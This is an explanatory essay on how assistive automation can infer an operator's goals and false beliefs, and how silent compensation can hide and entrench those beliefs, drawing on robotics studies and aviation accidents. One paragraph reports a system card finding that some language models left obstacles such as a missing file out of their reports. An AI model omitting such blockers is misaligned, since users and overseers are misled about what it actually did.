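Most research on intent inference comes from robotics, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and software helps with the movement. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, describe a typical system. It has a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table, and a model of how a person would move the joystick to reach each one. After every input it applies Bayes' rule:

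P(goal | inputs) ∝ P(inputs | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the system still has to scale the results so that they add up to 1. If the person pushes the joystick left, goals on the left become more likely.

Javdani and colleagues calculate P(inputs | goal) from what the joystick does without assistance. They assume the user knows this behavior and makes only random mistakes, with serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. A user with a settled false belief about the joystick would make the same mistake every time, and the system would treat each repetition as further evidence for the wrong goal.

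Newer systems have kept this assumption. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of goals with one that a language model adds to as the scene changes, so "put food in the oven" can join the list once the oven is open. But the system still updates each goal's probability by multiplying it by P(input | state, goal), with no term for what the person believes about the robot. If the inputs fit none of the proposed goals, the robot returns full control to the person. A person who was wrong about the controls could trigger that response even while pursuing a listed goal.

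### Inferring the goal and the belief together

The remedy is to treat the belief as a second unknown. If *g* is the goal, *b* the operator's belief about the system and *a* the input, then:

P(*g*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *g*, *b*) × P(*g*, *b*)

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a version for a series of actions, in which an observer tracks the person's goal and changing beliefs, as well as the state of the world. To make the calculation manageable, it assumes that the person knows the state of the world perfectly, which again rules out false beliefs.

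Suppose an Airbus A320's autopilot is in vertical-speed mode and the pilot enters "33" in the descent window, as happened on Air Inter 148. The aircraft will descend at 3,300 feet per minute. An assistant has to work out whether the pilot wants that steep descent or a gentle one of 3.3 degrees.

These numbers are invented. Before the entry, the pilot has a 0.98 probability of wanting a gentle descent and 0.02 of wanting a steep one. There is a 0.1 probability that the pilot wrongly believes angle mode is active, and 0.9 that they correctly believe vertical-speed mode is active. A pilot who wants a gentle descent enters "33" with probability 0.9 if they hold the false belief, but only 0.005 if they hold the correct one. A pilot who wants a steep descent enters "33" with probability 0.01 if they hold the false belief and 0.9 if they hold the correct one.

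An assistant that assumes a correct belief compares only two products:

- gentle: 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0049
- steep: 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018

The steep descent gets 0.018 / 0.0229, or 79%. An assistant that infers both unknowns compares four:

| Goal | Mode the pilot thinks is active | Before the entry | Chance of "33" | Product | After the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Angle | 0.098 | 0.9 | 0.08820 | 81% |
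| Gentle | Vertical speed | 0.882 | 0.005 | 0.00441 | 4% |
| Steep | Vertical speed | 0.018 | 0.9 | 0.01620 | 15% |
| Steep | Angle | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.02% |

The gentle descent now gets 85%, and the probability of mode confusion is 81%. The same entry from the same pilot leads to the opposite conclusion about the goal. The first assistant did not include mode confusion, the most likely explanation, as a possibility, so it gave most of the probability to a goal that pilots rarely have.

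The result depends heavily on how common the false belief is. If only 1% of pilots entering a number here think angle mode is active, the probability that the pilot wants the gentle descent falls to 43%, and the probability of mode confusion falls to 28%. The two goals are equally likely when the figure is about 1.5%. The Air Inter commission estimated the rate of this error per flying hour, but the assistant would need the share of entries that pilots make with the wrong mode in mind, including those they correct at once.

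### Learning what a user expects the controls to do

The example needed a list of possible beliefs. That is reasonable for an autopilot with two descent modes, but many false beliefs are a matter of degree, such as a belief about how quickly a vehicle will slow down. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead fit a model of the belief to the user's behaviour. They call this belief the user's internal dynamics, meaning what the user expects each action to do. Their method has three steps.

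**Describe how a user with a given belief would act.** The method gives each action *a* in each state *s* a score, which researchers call a soft Q-value:

Q(*s*, *a*) = average over *s*′ of [ R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γV(*s*′) ]

V(*s*) = log Σ exp Q(*s*, *a*), summed over all the actions available

Here *s*′ is the next state, R is the reward for the task, γ makes later rewards count for less, and V is the value of a state. The average is over the next states that the user expects, which may differ from the ones that would really follow. The user chooses an action with probability proportional to exp Q(*s*, *a*), so an action that scores 1 point lower is about 2.7 times less likely. The scores are "soft" because the user usually picks the best action but sometimes picks a slightly worse one.

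Researchers can infer the user's belief from tasks with known goals. If they tell the user where to go, they know R, and they can record the user's actions. The only unknown is what the user expected those actions to do. The software searches for the internal dynamics that make the recorded actions most probable, while keeping the scores consistent with the equations above. These dynamics can't be fitted to the machine's actual responses, because the user expected different ones.

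If the user has only one task and always heads for the same target, the search can find a useless answer, because a belief that any action leads straight there would explain everything the user does. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets and assume the same internal dynamics for all of them. They also try restricting the user's expected outcomes to ones that some real action could produce.

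**Choose the action that has the expected effect.** On a new task, the system doesn't know the goal. It takes the user's input, works out which next state the user expects, and carries out the action that will really lead there:

chosen action = the *a* that minimises D( expected next state given the user's input ‖ real next state given *a* )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The method defines the user's intent as the next state the user wants, so the system can help without working out the final goal. A version fitted to a pilot who reads the window in degrees would respond to "33" by descending at 3.3 degrees.

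### Tests on simulated and real users

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose true beliefs were known and could be compared with the inferred ones. In one test, the user moved around a grid of 49 squares with a scrambled internal model of the controls, so it might press a control expecting to move left and move down instead. The software recovered these beliefs more accurately with more training tasks. The beliefs were easier to recover when the scrambling was the same in every square than when it varied. Restricting the expected outcomes to real ones helped when the scrambling was uniform but had mixed effects when it varied.

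In another test, the user steered a moving point toward a target as if inertia did not exist. Without help, the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The software correctly inferred that the user ignored inertia and thought the keys set the point's speed, when they set its acceleration. With help, the user tended to steer the point straight to the target.

A third test compared ways of inferring the user's goals. A standard method that assumed the user's beliefs were correct learned the wrong rewards from a user with scrambled controls. It learned accurate rewards when given the internal dynamics that Reddy and colleagues' method had inferred. Estimating the rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

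The human test used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order, after a short practice. Each of the nine landing sites served as a separate task. The software compared the players' actions with 100 versions of the game's physics, and the actions made more sense in a slower game than in the real one. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and they often crashed.

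Assistance raised the success rate (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and lowered the crash rate (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). With two conditions, the square root of F is the number of standard errors between the averages, which is about 10.5 for successes and 11.2 for crashes. The paper gives the rates only in graphs. With assistance, players also made 84 control actions a minute, compared with 18 without it, and the lander moved 30% more slowly on average.

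This is strong evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that the software had found a false belief. Slowing down a difficult game would probably help most players, whatever they thought about gravity. A player who understands the physics but reacts slowly may also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants a safe landing, but it matters a great deal for a system that is supposed to correct the player's beliefs, because a player who is only slow to react has no false belief to correct.

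The study also provides little evidence about differences between people. The software assisted each player using a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted play. Reddy and colleagues then fitted a model to that player's own unassisted rounds and confirmed that the two models were the same. Whatever the software had detected was therefore common to all the players, whereas mode confusion can differ between two pilots in the same cockpit.

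### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from beliefs

In the "33" example, the pilot's entry had probability 0.9 under both leading explanations, so it did not change the odds between them, which stayed at 0.098 to 0.018, or about 5.4 to 1. The entry made both explanations more likely than their rivals, but the preference for mode confusion over the other leading explanation came entirely from the assumed priors.

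Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* is what the person wants, and the planner *p* is everything that turns wants into actions, including false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's behaviour, π:

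*p*(*R*) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. This is because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless. Observing behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

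Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity fails here. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

- the person wants nothing and acts out a fixed routine
- the person wants only to perform each action they perform, for its own sake
- the person dislikes exactly the actions they perform and always chooses what they like least

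Any sensible explanation of an operator's inputs has an opposite that fits them equally well, in which the operator wants the reverse and always chooses the worst action for getting it. Describing this second operator takes hardly any more information. For example, a driver who floors the accelerator may want to speed up and know which pedal it is, or may want to stop and think it is the brake.

The result holds only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, because simplicity depends on the language used to measure it. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting reasons, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones.

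The theorem allows for any planner, however strange. A designer of cockpit systems can safely ignore most of these planners, but the data alone can't justify ruling them out. That requires assumptions from outside the data, and researchers have tried several.

Reddy and colleagues assume that the operator's goal is known for some tasks. This works when researchers can set the goal, as in a training session, and when the operator's belief stays the same on later tasks. An airline could collect data with known goals in a simulator, where an instructor tells the pilot which descent to fly.

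**Operators do only what they believe is safe.** Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, builds a formal logic on this assumption. Each action has a safety precondition, a description of the circumstances in which it is safe. If a pilot acts while the precondition is false, it follows that the pilot believes it to be true:

pilot does *a*, and safe(*a*) is false ⇒ pilot falsely believes safe(*a*)

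Ahrenbach applies this to Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had probably blocked an airspeed sensor, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. Ahrenbach's preconditions for that action are that the controls are in the normal mode and the airspeed readings agree, so the logic implies that the pilot believed both were true. Ahrenbach proposes software that would make such deductions during a flight and act to correct the pilot.

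The logic reaches a definite answer because it rules out every other explanation of the pilot's input from the start. A startled pilot may pull back without any belief about the mode, and a pilot may knowingly take a risk. The answer also depends on what the analyst includes in the precondition. If Ahrenbach had left out the mode, he could not have inferred anything about mode confusion from the same pull on the stick.

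*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who want the same thing from a robot, but only one of them thinks it can move through walls. Each chooses between pairs of short routes. Their choices differ, but the paper's method recovers the same reward function from both. This works because the method assumes that people judge a route by the reward along the way plus what they expect to gain from where it ends, and that false beliefs affect only the expected gain. The method could infer the wrong reward function for a real person who judged routes differently.

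*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines when feedback from someone with false beliefs still reveals what that person wants. If a system has a model of how the person's beliefs shape the feedback, it can list all the goals that would have produced the same feedback. If those goals all assign the same value to everything the AI might do, any remaining differences between them don't matter. Designers can check this condition, but they still have to find out what the person believes.

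A system can also go wrong if false beliefs are the only explanation it considers for odd behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) account for both false beliefs and people's tendency to make plans and then abandon them. In one of their examples, a walker does not foresee that she will want to stop at a doughnut shop once she is close to it. An observer who considered only false beliefs might decide that she was confused about the route.

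### When the system's own actions change the belief

Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's internal dynamics stay the same. They consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it hard to control. The assumption is much weaker once the system begins to help, because the user then learns from how the machine behaves with that help.

Suppose a woman steering a robot arm thinks it responds half as strongly as it does, so she pushes the joystick twice as hard as necessary. The assistant detects this and halves her inputs. She then reads in the manual how strongly the arm responds and begins to push gently. If the assistant still relies on its old estimate, it will halve her correct inputs too, and the arm will stop short.

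The assistant also changes which of the pilot's beliefs are true. While it converts "33" into a descent of 3.3 degrees, entering "33" does produce a gentle descent. The pilot's expectation about the result is then true, but the belief that angle mode is active is still false. A model fitted before the assistance began describes what the pilot expected of a system that responded differently to the same input.

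The system's actions can also distort its estimate of the person's goal. If an assistant moves the arm towards a cup and then counts that movement as evidence that the person wants the cup, it will become increasingly confident in its first guess. Javdani and colleagues warn of this feedback and use only the person's inputs as evidence. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) gives the same rule for assistants that act alongside a person.

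But the assistant's actions can't simply drop out of the calculation, because the person sees them and may change their mind. A system can handle this by updating in two stages:

1. Predict the new belief: P(*b*ₜ) = Σ P(*b*ₜ | *b*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) × P(*b*ₜ₋₁), where *o*ₜ is what the operator has just seen, including anything the assistant did.
2. Correct the prediction with the operator's next input: multiply by P(*a*ₜ | *g*, *b*ₜ) and rescale.

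For simplicity, the first line omits the goal, which the system would track along with the belief. The first stage accounts for how the assistant's behaviour may have changed the operator's belief. The second stage uses only the operator's input as evidence.

The difficult part is P(*b*ₜ | *b*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which describes how people learn. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, tried to infer it from data. They recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot arm by hand gestures and fitted a neural network that predicted how each person's understanding would change after each movement. The robot then used these predictions to alter the person's commands in ways meant to help the person learn faster.

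Ten other people steered the robot arm around four targets while it drifted in one direction. When the robot was teaching, it exaggerated the drift at first, and people's commands were closer to the best possible ones than when they learned alone (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). Tian and colleagues could not measure what these people believed, so they used the quality of the commands instead. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and each session lasted only a few minutes, so it is unknown how well the learning model would fit other people.

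Tian and colleagues also assume in their model that people plan as if the robot were contributing nothing. But a person who knows that an assistant is there could attribute a surprising movement to either the machine or the assistant, so their beliefs may change differently from those of someone who plans as if there were no assistance.

### Recognising what someone thinks a robot will do

A second-order model can include an operator's beliefs about more than a system's physics, such as its goals or the information it has. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) tested whether people's movements reveal what they think a robot will do.

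Brooks and Szafir recruited 102 people online to play a simple game on a grid. Each player had to move a character past a virtual robot to one of three targets without colliding with the robot. The robot followed one of four strategies: it stayed still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place, or chased the player. The researchers told players which strategy to expect, gave them a practice round, and made them predict one of the robot's moves correctly before they could go on, so the researchers could be fairly sure what each player believed.

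The software calculated how probable the player's moves would be under each of the four possible beliefs, then chose the belief that made them most probable. The rewards in its model were set using data from ten players, and it was tested on data from the other 92. It identified the right belief 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the right belief was among its top two 78.5% of the time, compared with 50%.

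The software mostly confused strategies that call for the same behaviour. A player can safely pass close to a robot that stays still or heads for a known place, but should keep away from one that moves at random or gives chase. The software could usually tell which of these two groups the player believed the robot was in. Sarter and Woods avoided the same problem by asking pilots about aborting a takeoff at 40 knots rather than at 80.

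Brooks and Szafir also expected that accounting for these beliefs would help the software infer which target the player was heading for, but they found no clear improvement over treating the robot as a fixed obstacle. A player who expects a chase takes a detour but still ends up at the same target, so the goal soon becomes obvious anyway. In the "33" example, by contrast, including the belief reversed the conclusion about the goal. Joint inference should help most when the operator's false belief makes one goal look like another.

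The researchers had made sure that all of these players had correct beliefs. The study therefore shows that movements carry some information about beliefs, but not whether software can detect a false one. The software also treated each player's belief as fixed throughout a round. Brooks and Szafir recommend combining their method with a prediction of how beliefs change, as in the two-stage update above.

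The quality of the model of human behaviour matters here too. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) found that a model based on how people actually behave predicted what they would infer about an AI partner's goal better than one that assumed ideal behaviour.

### A learner that estimates what its teacher thinks it knows

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) also had the system respond when it detected a false belief about itself. In their experiment, a person teaches a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards, which vary in colour, fill, number and shape, into two bins. A rule might be that red cards go in the first bin and blue cards in the second, while green ones can go in either. The teacher places one card at a time, and the learner replies with a statement about the rule. The teacher ends the session when they think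 the learner knows the rule.

Teachers easily overestimate what the learner has understood. Someone teaching the red and blue rule may keep placing red and blue cards without noticing that the same cards also fit a rule about shape. Callaghan and colleagues model two causes. One is that teachers tend to choose examples that resemble the rule and overlook those that would exclude other rules. The other is confirmation bias, which leads teachers to expect the learner's replies to be about the rule being taught.

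The learner keeps probabilities for combinations of a rule *r* and a model of the teacher *m*. The model includes *h*, the teacher's beliefs about what the learner knows. In simplified notation, the learner updates these probabilities after each card as follows:

new P(*r*, *m*) ∝ P(card | *r*, *m*) × Σ old P(*r*′, *m*′) × P(*r* | *r*′) × P(*h* | *h*′, teacher's last action)

Primes mark values from the previous turn. The first term favours rules and teacher models that would have led to the card the teacher has just placed. P(*r* | *r*′) allows the rule to change. The last term is nested because it updates the learner's estimate of how the teacher has updated their estimate of the learner. A biased teacher model gains probability if it predicts the teacher's cards better than an unbiased one.

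The learner normally makes a single statement about something it is unsure of, such as "I think the Class is Shape." It adds a second kind of statement when it detects a large enough gap between what it knows and what the teacher thinks it knows. For example, it may reply, "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape," and add that fill is still possible. With just one model of the teacher, the rule for adding it comes down to:

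value = own probability × probability the teacher attributes to the learner × the gap between them

Suppose the learner gives "the class is colour" a probability of 0.5, and the teacher thinks the learner is 95% sure of it. The value is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.21, where 0.45 is the gap between the two probabilities. If the teacher instead thinks the learner is only 5% sure, the gap is the same but the value is about 0.01. The rule therefore responds mainly to teachers who overestimate the learner's confidence. The learner speaks up when the value exceeds a threshold, which Callaghan and colleagues set by experiment.

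In trial runs with simulated teachers, the learner ended up 99% confident in the right model when the teacher was biased and 90% confident when it wasn't. Even with the unbiased teacher, the learner made one statement of the second kind, which misidentified the shape the teacher had in mind.

Callaghan and colleagues then recruited 35 people, but excluded three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. The remaining 30 each taught three learners. The first learner had the second-order model. The second made two statements at the moments when the second-order model would have made them, but both were about its own uncertainty. The third made two statements about its own uncertainty at random moments. These comparisons helped separate the effect of the statements' content from the effects of their timing and of simply hearing more from the learner.

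The main measure was how informative each card was, as a share of what the best available card would have told the learner:

| When the teacher placed the card | Overall result | Differences between learners |
|---|---|---|
| After one statement | F(2,58) = 7.163, p < 0.002 | The second-order learner and the one that copied its timing both did better than the random one |
| After two statements | F(2,58) = 7.888, p < 0.0009 | The second-order learner did better than both of the others |

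The first row suggests that speaking at the right moment helps, and the second suggests that mentioning the teacher's apparent misunderstanding also helps. For the second comparison, Callaghan and colleagues left out the random learner's earliest turns, because it could make two statements very early, when many informative cards were still available.

Teachers also rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, giving it an average of 3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others. They were not significantly more confident that it was learning or that they understood what it knew, and they did not find its statements more relevant or the session more pleasant. Many said they couldn't tell the learners apart. They needed somewhat fewer cards to finish with it, but the overall difference among the three learners was not statistically significant (p < 0.082). Thinking time per card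 and session length did not differ significantly either.

Two other measures come closest to showing whether teachers' beliefs about the learner became more accurate. A teacher who tries to end the session too early must think the learner knows more than it does. Teachers did this less often with the second-order learner, but the evidence was weak (p < 0.100). A teacher who continues after the learner has worked out the rule must think it knows less than it does, and the number of these unnecessary cards did not differ significantly. The study therefore supports the claim that second-order feedback improves what people do next, but does not establish how far it corrects their beliefs about the learner.

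An autopilot's task would be easier than the card-game learner's in some ways, because it has an exact record of its own mode and the pilot might have only a handful of modes in mind. But the learner gets new evidence from the teacher every turn, and a wrong guess wastes a few seconds. The autopilot may have to estimate the pilot's belief from a single number entered for the whole descent.

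## What happens when automation compensates for the operator's mistake

If an assistant silently turns a pilot's "33" into a 3.3-degree descent, the pilot will still think angle mode is active and might later enter "33" in an aircraft without the assistant.

Silent compensation like this can go wrong in four ways:

- The operator's errors stop producing visible consequences, so a false belief survives.
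- The operator credits the good results to the false belief and becomes surer of it.
- The system learns from inputs that its own help has shaped, so it misjudges the operator.
- The help ends abruptly at its limit, and the operator inherits a problem they didn't know about.

### Norman's argument about feedback

Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand its operators' problems instead of eliminating them. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for the Royal Society that appeared in its journal in 1990, attributed many of these problems to automation that acts without giving people feedback. He thought automation that kept them informed would do much less harm.

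One of his cases comes from a report a captain filed in 1987. Soon after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling, even though all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, the two sides were about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding the wings level.

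The crew could have seen the evidence, because this autopilot moves the same wheel that the pilots use. Nobody noticed the wheel until they had seen the fuel gauge and had a reason to look. When Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer also missed the wheel, although he had read the report of the original leak.

Norman then compares two imaginary flights, one in which the captain hands control to the autopilot and another in which the first officer takes over and flies by hand. If fuel leaks from one wing, the autopilot and the first officer will both hold the wings level, but Norman expects the first officer to remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." The captain would then start looking for a cause.

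This comparison is a thought experiment, and Norman was still planning a real experiment when he wrote. Replacing the autopilot with a person also doesn't guarantee feedback. Norman describes a commuter flight that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after the captain became incapacitated and may have died at the controls. The first officer made his callouts and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman uses the crash as evidence that missing feedback is dangerous with or without automation.

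He blames automation of an "intermediate level of intelligence", which is good enough to take over a task but can't handle every abnormality or communicate what it is doing. He proposes making it either less intelligent or more so. He also explains that designers leave feedback out because the automation can do its task without it. An autopilot can hold the wings level without showing how much it is correcting, so a designer asked only for level wings has no need to add that display.

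In the fuel leak, the autopilot compensated for a fault in the aircraft. An assistant that corrects "33" compensates for the pilot's mistake, but it removes the same sign of a problem, a difference between what the pilot expected and what the aircraft did. The crew with the fuel leak would have had a false belief about their fuel, while the pilot who enters "33" has a false belief about the automation and may act on it every time they use that window.

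### How hidden errors preserve a false belief

A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose an operator's belief about a machine is wrong by some amount, and each time the machine surprises them they correct 20% of the error. If compensation leaves only a share *v* of each surprise visible, they correct only that share of the 20%. After *n* trials, the part of the original error that remains is:

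remaining error = (1 − 0.2*v*)ⁿ

| Trials | No compensation (*v* = 1) | Nine-tenths of each surprise hidden (*v* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 5 | 33% | 90% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
| 20 | 1% | 67% |

With compensation, the operator would need about 110 trials to learn what they would otherwise learn in ten.

The formula assumes that people learn a little from even a tiny surprise. But they may ignore any deviation too small to matter, in which case the false belief would never shrink. It would then be better to hide nine surprises out of ten completely and leave the tenth at full size. By the formula, 80% of the error would remain after ten trials, nearly the same as before, but the operator would have had one surprise large enough to notice.

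A system can also make surprises larger. Tian and colleagues programmed a robot arm to teach its users, and at first it exaggerated its own drift. If this made each surprise 50% larger (*v* = 1.5), only 3% of the error would remain after ten trials. However, the operator performs worse while learning, which may be acceptable on a practice task but not on an approach to Strasbourg.

A system that reports on its work in words can hide a consequence by leaving it out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two language models that can carry out long tasks for a user. In two tests, they were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models' safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's overview, relayed in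 Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

These tests measured what the models reported, not what users came to believe. But suppose a user asks for a sales forecast and thinks they have attached this year's figures when they have attached nothing. If the model uses last year's figures and doesn't mention the missing file, it has compensated for the mistake, and the user will go on thinking that the forecast uses this year's figures. If the model had stopped or mentioned the missing file, the user would have found out immediately.

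### How good results strengthen a false belief

Hidden errors alone would leave the operator as confident as before. Confidence can grow if the operator also counts each good result as evidence.

Take a driver whose lane centring switches off whenever the driver steers, as Tesla's did in the survey by Mueller and colleagues. The driver is 70% sure that it stays on. Now suppose, for illustration, that an assistant silently switches it back on every time. After each steering correction, the car stays neatly in its lane. The driver reasons that this would happen 95% of the time if lane centring had stayed on, but only 50% of the time if it had switched off, since the road might happen to be straight. Each smooth outcome is therefore 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times likelier under the wrong model. After five of them, Bayes' rule gives:

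odds on the wrong model = (0.7 / 0.3) × 1.9⁵ ≈ 58 to 1

The driver is now 98% sure. The arithmetic is right, but the 50% is wrong for this car. With the assistant at work, a smooth outcome is 95% likely whether or not steering switches lane centring off. The correct ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and the driver should have stayed at 70%. The false belief grows stronger only because the driver doesn't know about the assistant's help or forgets to allow for it.

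The added confidence also makes the belief harder to correct. Suppose the assistant fails once and the car drifts. The driver thinks a drift is ten times as likely if lane centring has switched off (50% against 5%). A driver who was 70% sure that lane centring was on would drop to 19% after one drift. A driver who started at 70% but has since had five smooth outcomes would drop only to 85%, still above the original 70%, and would need a second drift to fall below half.

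Real drivers don't calculate like this. Five smooth outcomes on the same straight road are weaker evidence than five on different roads, so even a driver who reasoned carefully and didn't know about the assistant should be less than 98% confident. The calculation shows how the effect could arise but doesn't estimate its size in practice.

### What the Lunar Lander players thought they understood

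Ratings from the *Lunar Lander* study offer some evidence about real people. The assistance replaced each player's input with whichever action would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Reddy and colleagues asked the 12 players how far they agreed with ten statements about playing with and without it, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These five bear most closely on what the players believed:

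| Statement | Without help | With help | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | < .01 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 | < .0001 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | < .01 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | > .05 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | < .001 |

Players felt that they understood the physics better when software was changing their inputs to suit a mistaken idea of the physics. They may have credited their success to their own understanding, which would also explain the rise in agreement with "I improved over time."

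The answers about "my actions" are stranger, because players didn't report that the software was overriding them. Without help, the game carried out every action exactly as the player entered it, so a literal answer would have been 7. With help, it often carried out a different action, so a literal answer would have been lower. The average instead rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and with 12 players the study could easily have missed a real change in either direction.

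A more charitable reading of the ratings is that the players described the assisted game correctly. Assistance made the lander respond more as they expected, so they could predict it better. By "my actions" they may have meant what they were trying to do, which would explain why they gave a rating of only 4.83 without help, when the game obeyed every key but the lander kept crashing. On this reading, the players had no false belief about the game they were playing.

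That defence holds only while the help lasts and works well. A player who has learned the assisted game will make wrong predictions as soon as the software switches off, reaches a situation it can't correct, or is replaced by a different version. The defence also fails if the player has to distinguish their own actions from the software's, for example to explain a crash or to decide whether they are ready to fly alone. Even with help, players on average disagreed with the statement "I didn't crash", so the assisted game didn't always behave as they wanted.

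None of the ten statements was about whether players thought software was altering their inputs. The simplest way to decide between the two readings would be to turn the help off without warning and ask players to predict what the lander would do after each key press. Players who had only learned the assisted game would predict its behaviour and be wrong about the unassisted one, while those who also knew they had been getting help would expect their predictions to fail.

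The study came close to such a test, because some players had the assisted rounds first and then played without help. If help had preserved or strengthened their false beliefs, they should have done worse in those unassisted rounds than players who hadn't yet had help. Reddy and colleagues varied the order so that practice would not distort the overall comparison, but they report the results for both orders together. With only 12 players, a comparison between the two orders would have been weak anyway.

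### When the system learns from its own help

The third problem arises inside the assistant. The woman steering the robot arm was pushing twice as hard as she needed to, and the assistant halved her pushes. Suppose she never reads the manual. The arm now goes where she wants, so she keeps pushing just as hard.

After a hundred such pushes, an assistant that treats each one as new evidence will assign a very high probability to the operator misjudging the arm. But a double-strength push is now right, because she is controlling the arm and the assistant together. Someone who had always known the arm's true strength and had adapted to the help would push the same way, so the assistant's record of inputs would be the same in both cases.

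The assistant's estimate of her error can also drift. Suppose she wants the arm to move a little faster and pushes at 2.2 times the necessary strength. The assistant treats the extra force as a larger error and divides by 2.2, so the arm moves no faster. She pushes at 2.5 times the necessary strength, then at 3, and the assistant cancels each increase. If the help then stops, the arm will move three times as far as she intends. Her original mistake would only have doubled the movement; she learned the rest of the error by adapting to the assistant. These numbers are invented, but any assistant that keeps refitting its model to inputs that it has influenced could behave this way.

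Reddy and colleagues fitted the model only to unassisted play, which kept the assistance from distorting the evidence. A system in daily use would have to withdraw its help occasionally to collect more of this evidence, and in the meantime its model would not reflect anything the operator had learned. The two-stage update described earlier would avoid this, but it needs a model of how the operator learns.

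### When the help runs out

Norman's best-known case is China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 whose outer right engine lost power over the Pacific in February 1985. In his account, the loss was gradual, and the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had no time to work out the cause before the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet.

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) supports the main point but changes the account, because it shows that the crew knew about the engine trouble. The flight engineer saw that the engine's gauges did not respond when the throttles moved forward, and he told the captain that it had flamed out. While the aircraft was slowing down, the captain had him try to restart the engine at 41,000 feet, although the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000.

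The crew apparently missed how much correction the aircraft needed to fly straight. With thrust missing on the right, the nose swings to the right and the right wing drops. A pilot would counter this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot did not use the rudder. It could only hold the left wing down with the ailerons and spoilers, the movable panels on the wings. As the aircraft slows, those panels have less effect, so the autopilot has to move them further.

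The captain disconnected the autopilot because he wanted to lower the nose faster than the autopilot was. The first officer had just looked up from the radio and seen a slight bank to the right, which suggests that the autopilot was already failing to keep the wings level. After the captain disconnected it, the aircraft yawed and rolled further. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's pitch and bank relative to the horizon, turned on its side. The other two indicators showed the same, and the first officer concluded that his and the captain's had both failed. The aircraft had entered cloud by then, and the captain did not regain control until it came out at about 11,000 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

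The pilots' disbelief in their instruments is easier to understand if they thought the aircraft had been nearly balanced. An aircraft that has been level for minutes doesn't usually roll onto its side when someone lowers the nose. The instruments were showing the effect of an imbalance that the autopilot had mostly hidden until then.

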